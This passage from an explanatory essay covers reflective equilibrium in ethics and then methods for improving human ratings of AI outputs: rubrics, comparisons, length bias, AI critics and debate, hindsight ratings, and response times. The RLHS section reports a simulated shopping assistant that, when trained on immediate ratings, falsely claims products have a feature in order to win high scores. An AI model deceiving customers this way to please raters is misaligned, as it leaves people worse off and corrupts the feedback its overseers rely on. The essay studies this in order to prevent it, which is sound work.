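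### What if people end up in different places?

People who start with different verdicts may reach different equilibria, and the same person may reach different ones at different times. Scanlon suggests going back to find where two people's reasoning diverged, such as in their initial verdicts or the principles they considered. Each can then ask whether the other made the better choice at that point. If neither choice looks worse, he is willing to say that both views are equally justified. This would disappoint someone who hoped the method would lead everyone to the same moral truth.

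Simulations suggest that agreement is hard to achieve. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium of their own. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. They conclude that philosophers have underestimated this problem.

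In his later work, Rawls hoped only that people with different religions and moral philosophies could accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. Alice Baderin proposes that philosophers should also test their principles against the public's verdicts on particular cases. She values these verdicts because they are independent of philosophical principles, which philosophers' own verdicts rarely are. Rawls set a similar requirement in 1951, that judges should not reach their verdicts by applying a theory.

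### Tracing verdicts to their causes

Philosophers also refine verdicts by finding out what causes them and discounting those with a suspicious origin. An argument for discounting a verdict because of its origin is called a debunking argument. In 2001 Joshua Greene and others scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" cases such as Push than impersonal ones such as Switch.

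Peter Singer attributes the difference to evolution. For most of human history, people could kill each other only at close range, so we evolved a strong emotional response to that kind of violence but not to diverting trolleys. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only in the last two centuries, so he gives little weight to our special horror at Push. Greene similarly argues that automatic reactions work well on problems that evolution, culture or experience has prepared us for, but that we should not rely on them for unfamiliar ones.

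Applied to Push, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge Push more harshly than Switch because the killing is close and physical.
2. Whether a killing is close and physical makes no moral difference.
3. The harsher verdict is therefore no evidence that Push is morally worse than Switch.

Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends entirely on its second premise. That premise is a moral claim, which no brain scan could establish. If we are justified in accepting it, he argues, we can conclude that closeness doesn't matter just by thinking about the two cases. Appealing to evolution alone doesn't help either, because evolution presumably also shaped our concern for the five people on the track.

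Berker is right that the argument needs a moral premise, and this premise seems to rest on an intuition, so a debunker cannot consistently reject all intuitions. The argument also depends on its first premise, which introspection cannot establish. Many philosophers have explained their verdict on Push by saying that pushing the man uses his death as a means. Greene later found that more people approve of dropping the man through a trapdoor with a switch than of pushing him by hand. His death is a means of stopping the trolley in both versions, so that feature cannot explain the difference in approval. Nearly everyone agrees that it makes no moral difference whether the killer uses his hands or a switch. Together, these two points discredit part of the reaction to Push, but not all of it, since many people also object to the trapdoor.

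Singer thinks such findings count against reflective equilibrium itself, because the method gives our verdicts a central role. Folke Tersman replies that the method can make use of the findings. A philosopher who accepts Singer's argument can exclude the suspect verdicts at the start, or let them in and revise them later in light of their theory. Singer thinks a method that can absorb any criticism in this way is close to vacuous. Scanlon accepts much of this complaint, but says the method still rules out privileging or dismissing a whole class of judgements before the process begins.

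### Should abstract intuitions count for more?

Michael Huemer, whose principle gives every seeming some initial weight, agrees that some moral intuitions deserve much less trust than others. In his 2008 paper "Revisionary Intuitionism", he recommends discounting those open to known distortions, such as culture, evolved emotions or self-interest. Vivid cases can easily trigger these distortions. Huemer has more confidence in certain abstract claims, for example that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. It is hard to think of an emotion or interest that would lead people to accept this if it were false. Like Sidgwick, he is willing to let such claims overrule much of ordinary morality.

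We may also accept a false abstract claim because it fits the ordinary examples that come to mind and we don't notice an exception. The naive comprehension axiom is highly abstract and unemotional, yet one strange case, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, refutes it. A philosopher who gives too little weight to verdicts about cases therefore loses one of her best ways of finding mistakes in her principles.

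Abstract intuitions may seem less biased only because psychologists have tested them less. In most experiments on framing and order, psychologists asked people about particular stories. Researchers could test Huemer's proposal by also varying the wording and order of abstract principles and checking whether people's answers are more stable than their answers about stories.

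## How can raters' judgements of AI outputs be improved?

Developers can discard doubtful ratings, much as philosophers filter verdicts, but they also control how the ratings are collected. They can change the question, the information they give raters, when they ask, or how they use the answers. Better ratings do not guarantee a better model, since a reward model may already have averaged out most of the random errors. Few researchers have trained a model on the improved ratings to check whether it performs better.

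### Rubrics or comparisons?

Developers who want careful judgements often give raters a rubric, hoping that scoring separate criteria will make them rely less on a vague overall impression. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete each of 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a motion to dismiss, at three levels: intermediate, good and excellent. The instructions covered six qualities, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity.

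Each lawyer alternated between two methods. On one task she scored three outputs, one from each level, against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. On the next she compared three outputs in pairs and picked the better one each time. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-quality output came out ahead** | 54.2% | 66.9% |
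| **Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements** | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| **Median time per judgement** | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the order is exactly as intended, and 0 means no relationship. Judgements with a success rate of 66.9 per cent can produce a nearly perfect ranking because about 17 lawyers made each comparison on each task. If their errors were independent, a majority of 17 would be right 93 per cent of the time. The pooled comparisons put the two levels in the right order in 82 of 90 cases, or 91 per cent.

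The lawyers' errors seem to have been nearly independent. Two lawyers who made the same comparison favoured the same level 55.3 per cent of the time, close to the 55.7 per cent expected of independent judges who are each right 66.9 per cent of the time. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each output, so the lawyers usually read different ones and a misleading paragraph in one version could not mislead them all.

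Averaging scores across raters did little to improve the rubrics' results, which put the levels in the right order in only 51 of 90 cases. As Yang and colleagues explain, adding raters brings the average closer to whatever the rubric rewards, which may not be the quality it was meant to measure. When they compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time. Other rubrics might have separated the levels better.

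### Did length drive the result?

The higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer output would almost always have been right. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. The share of choices favouring the excellent output fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

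A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q), both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the advantage was therefore associated with length, and if the lengths were equal, lawyers would choose the excellent output about 57 per cent of the time. At that rate, a majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right only about 72 per cent of the time. The share not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 57 per cent of the original advantage.

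This does not prove that the lawyers were biased, because the weaker output may have improved when the model had more space. But Yang and colleagues accept that comparisons may have been quicker partly because lawyers used shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. The most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, also did worst at picking the output intended to be better. They chose it 56 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those with three years or less. Only seven lawyers were in the senior group and three in the junior group, so the gap may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers care less about length, or disagree with the researchers about what makes legal work good.

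Yang and colleagues tested rubrics and comparisons as ways to evaluate outputs, but did not train a model with either. For training, they cite two studies that favour rubrics. In one, models that learned from rubrics followed instructions better than models that learned from an ordinary reward model. In the other, training with rubrics worked better than training with overall scores in medicine and science. A rubric also records why an output lost, which helps a developer fix the fault. Comparisons seem better for ranking similar legal outputs, provided the developer controls for length.

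### The choice of scale

Developers who ask for scores must also choose a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied only the scale. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, with tasks ranging from judging whether two sentences mean the same thing to judging the quality of a chatbot's reply. Everyone could give fractional scores, so 3.5 out of 5 could express exactly the same judgement as 7 out of 10.

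Average human and model scores were highly reliable on all three scales, but they agreed with each other best on the scale from 0 to 5 and worst on the scale from 0 to 10. The best scale varied between collections. On open-ended tasks such as rating replies, a single model often gave the same item noticeably different scores on different scales, even after the researchers converted the scores to a common range.

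Li and colleagues measured agreement between people and models, which is useful to a developer who wants a model to stand in for human raters. But this agreement does not show which scale produces the most accurate human scores, or whether a reward model would learn more from that scale's scores. Researchers should check that different scales give the same results before comparing scores from studies that used them.

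### Breaking replies into claims

A person who compares two long replies has to find the differences before she can judge them. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface that helps raters find them. A language model splits each reply into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface fades the claims that matter less to the user's question and draws links between similar claims in the two replies. The rater can still read the original text.

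In an experiment with 160 people, each participant judged five pairs of replies with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the reference answers 66.3 per cent of the time with the new interface and 61.6 per cent with the ordinary one. The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out answers that participants gave with complete certainty. Each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

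If three raters are each right 61.6 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 67.1 per cent of the time. The interface therefore improved one person's answers almost as much as adding two more raters would have, and it took an extra 18 seconds.

The reference answers were choices made by earlier human raters, taken from the public dataset HH-RLHF, so a better match means closer agreement with those raters, including any biases they had. The experiment used only ten pairs, after the researchers had removed pairs that differed much in length or required specialist knowledge. Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which disappear when a text becomes a list of claims. Their experiment shows an improvement in the data, but it is unknown whether a model would learn better from it.

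### AI critics and debaters

An AI assistant can also point out flaws in an output to raters. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50 per cent more flaws than they did unaided. Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser that researchers had randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer.

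An adviser assigned to mislead the judge half the time is a weak comparison for debate. A capable model that gives its own best answer is often right, so a judge who consults it may not need a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies that used this harder comparison. Overall, people with extra forms of AI help did no better than people who simply consulted the model, though the model was already highly accurate, which left little room for improvement. The paper's authors knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such a method than with open consultation of a modern frontier model.

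Results are more encouraging when people check work that they could not easily have produced. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions, critiqued an AI model's answers, or critiqued its critiques. They were worse than the model at answering. But on one set of mathematics questions, where 46.1 per cent of the model's answers were right, people who critiqued those answers reached 53.1 per cent accuracy. The model's own critiques reached about 47.7 per cent, and people who critiqued them reached 56.3 per cent. On an English exam with a larger model, people took an average of 22 minutes to answer and 15 minutes to judge critiques. These questions have right answers, so a faulty critique is easier to expose than it would be in an argument about whether a reply is kind.

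Help can also lower a rater's accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave raters an AI fact-checker for sentences the AI was less confident about. On these sentences, the AI was significantly less accurate than people working alone. Raters who adopt its verdicts will therefore tend to do worse, but those who use only the search results and quotations it has collected may do better. This is a reason to show raters the evidence before the AI's conclusion.

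These results all concern the judges' accuracy. If a developer trained a model on assisted ratings, the assistant's mistakes could enter the training data along with its useful corrections.

### Rating after the consequences

Some ratings go wrong because the rater cannot yet see the consequences of a reply, as with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they use simulated ones.

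Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The assistant describes the televisions, either truthfully or by claiming that two of them have 8K resolution.
2. A simulated customer decides whether to buy one.
3. A language model works out what the customer discovers at home. It has not seen the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant cannot influence its prediction.
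4. The customer rates the assistant.

In ordinary RLHF, the rating comes before the third step, and a false claim can earn a high score. To measure what customers really gained, Liang and colleagues gave 0 points for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays £500 when the cheapest suitable set costs £400 scores 0.8.

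Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers more satisfied, but their average score fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, both satisfaction and the average score rose, and the score ended above zero. The trained models also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although the researchers had trained them only on shopping.

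This is evidence about trained models, which most of the other methods lack. Liang and colleagues also report a study in which human users made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the assistants trained on hindsight. The main weakness of this evidence is that a language model played the customers and raters during training. It would be much harder to simulate what happens to someone who follows a chatbot's advice to leave a job than to check in a simulation whether a television has 8K resolution.

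Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from real users. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it happened, and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it, on average 44 hours later. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. People changed their rating of the reply's trustworthiness in 40 of those, and lowered it in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied.

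The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. The *p*-value was 0.045, and trust was one of five qualities tested, so the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. If most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, random changes would also tend to lower them. Researchers could separate hindsight from noise by asking a second group to rate again after the same interval, with no related event in between. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and their system does not train or adjust the chatbot.

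### Repeated items and unequal weights

Developers can also improve a set of ratings after collecting it, if they planned for this in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest including a few repeated or reworded items in each rater's work. They would exclude or down-weight answers that look like non-attitudes, and rewrite the question if raters seem to be constructing preferences on the spot. If raters have misread the task, they need better instructions. In their data, raters' background, politics and personality barely predicted how consistent they were, so developers probably cannot screen for consistency when they recruit.

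Down-weighting can be better than removing a rater altogether. Suppose that two unbiased raters score the same reply and make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second:

| Method | Variance of the result |
|---|---|
| **Average the two equally** | 1.25 |
| **Use only the steadier rater** | 1.00 |
| **Give the steadier rater 80% of the weight** | 0.80 |

The weights in the last row are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives the lowest possible variance. But real raters may also be biased, and a rater who always picks the longer reply will pass every test of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting raters produces a better reward model.

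### Letting raters mark several answers

Sometimes a rater hesitates because two answers are both reasonable. A remark may be toxic if it is meant seriously and harmless if it is a joke. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing her to choose one answer destroys information. Suppose that 100 people rate each of two remarks, and that people who find both answers reasonable choose between them at random:

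| | Remark 1 | Remark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Only "toxic" is reasonable** | 40 | 10 |
| **Only "not toxic" is reasonable** | 60 | 30 |
| **Both are reasonable** | 0 | 60 |
| **Choose "toxic" when forced** | 40 | 40 |
| **Would accept "toxic"** | 40 | 70 |

The forced answers are identical for both remarks, but a website that removes anything most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the first and remove the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the missing information from forced answers alone, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. Developers can therefore add a clearly defined "maybe", or let raters mark every answer they find reasonable.

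Guerdan and colleagues then compared eight models on 11 rating tasks to examine how developers choose an AI model to replace human raters. On a toxicity task, forced answers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look like the best judge and Mistral Small the second worst. When the researchers allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's. However, they had only forced answers from people, so they had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted another, and the size of the error depends on that assumption. In their simulations, collecting both forced and multiple answers for 100 items was nearly as good as collecting both for every item. These results concern the choice of a judge, and a developer would still have to test whether multiple answers improve training.

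### Response time

A rater who picks one reply immediately probably prefers it more strongly than one who picks it after a long hesitation. Psychologists explain this with drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until it favours one of them strongly enough. People with a strong preference reach that point sooner. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) argues that using response times as well as choices lets a reward model learn from fewer choices.

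Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only the order of the times, and compare times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one rater, because some people read faster than others. Suppose that she chooses A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds. Let s₁ be the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B, and s₂ the gap between its scores for C and D. The method ranks the faster choice first, the slower one second and a fixed score of zero last, and gives this ranking the probability

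P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42. Swapping the two gaps lowers it to 0.17. Training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible, so it favours a wider gap for the faster choice. The fixed zero keeps both gaps positive, so the model also learns which reply she preferred. With only one choice to rank, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

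On artificial data, this method matched the accuracy of standard training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues trained models, but they simulated the response times, and in their language test they instead took agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference. Real times would be harder to interpret, because a rater needs longer for a long reply whatever she thinks of it. She may also decide quickly because she relies on an easy cue such as length or a confident tone, and the method would then treat her least careful judgements as her strongest preferences.

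### More raters or more items?

With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between asking several people about each reply and asking one person about more replies. The answer depends on what the ratings are for. Suppose that the aim is to estimate the average quality of a model's replies, and that all errors are independent:

variance of the estimate = (variance between replies) / (number of replies) + (variance between raters) / (total number of ratings)

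The budget fixes the second term, but the first shrinks as the number of replies grows. If the variance between replies is 1 and the variance between raters is 3, a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, close to what Broukhim and colleagues found for written replies. Here are three ways to allocate 300 ratings under those assumptions.

| Replies | Raters for each | Standard error of the model's average | Reliability of each reply's score |
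|---|---|---|---|
| **300** | 1 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| **100** | 3 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| **30** | 10 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

With 300 ratings in total, rating 300 replies once each gives the best estimate of the model's average, but little information about any particular reply. Having ten people rate each of 30 replies gives much better scores for those replies and a worse estimate of the average. This comparison assumes that new items cost nothing, which is unrealistic in a field such as law, where an expert may have to write every task. It also assumes that many different people share the work, since a single rater's bias would affect all 300 scores.

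Yang and colleagues had about 17 lawyers for each comparison but only 30 tasks, so their pooled rankings are better evidence about those tasks than about legal work in general. For training, it is less clear whether to collect more judgements per comparison or more comparisons. If raters are right 67 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a developer can use 300 judgements as 300 separate labels, or collect three per comparison and get 100 majority labels that are right 75 per cent of the time. Which set produces the better reward model depends on how much the model can learn from additional examples, so the developer would have to train a model on each and compare the results.
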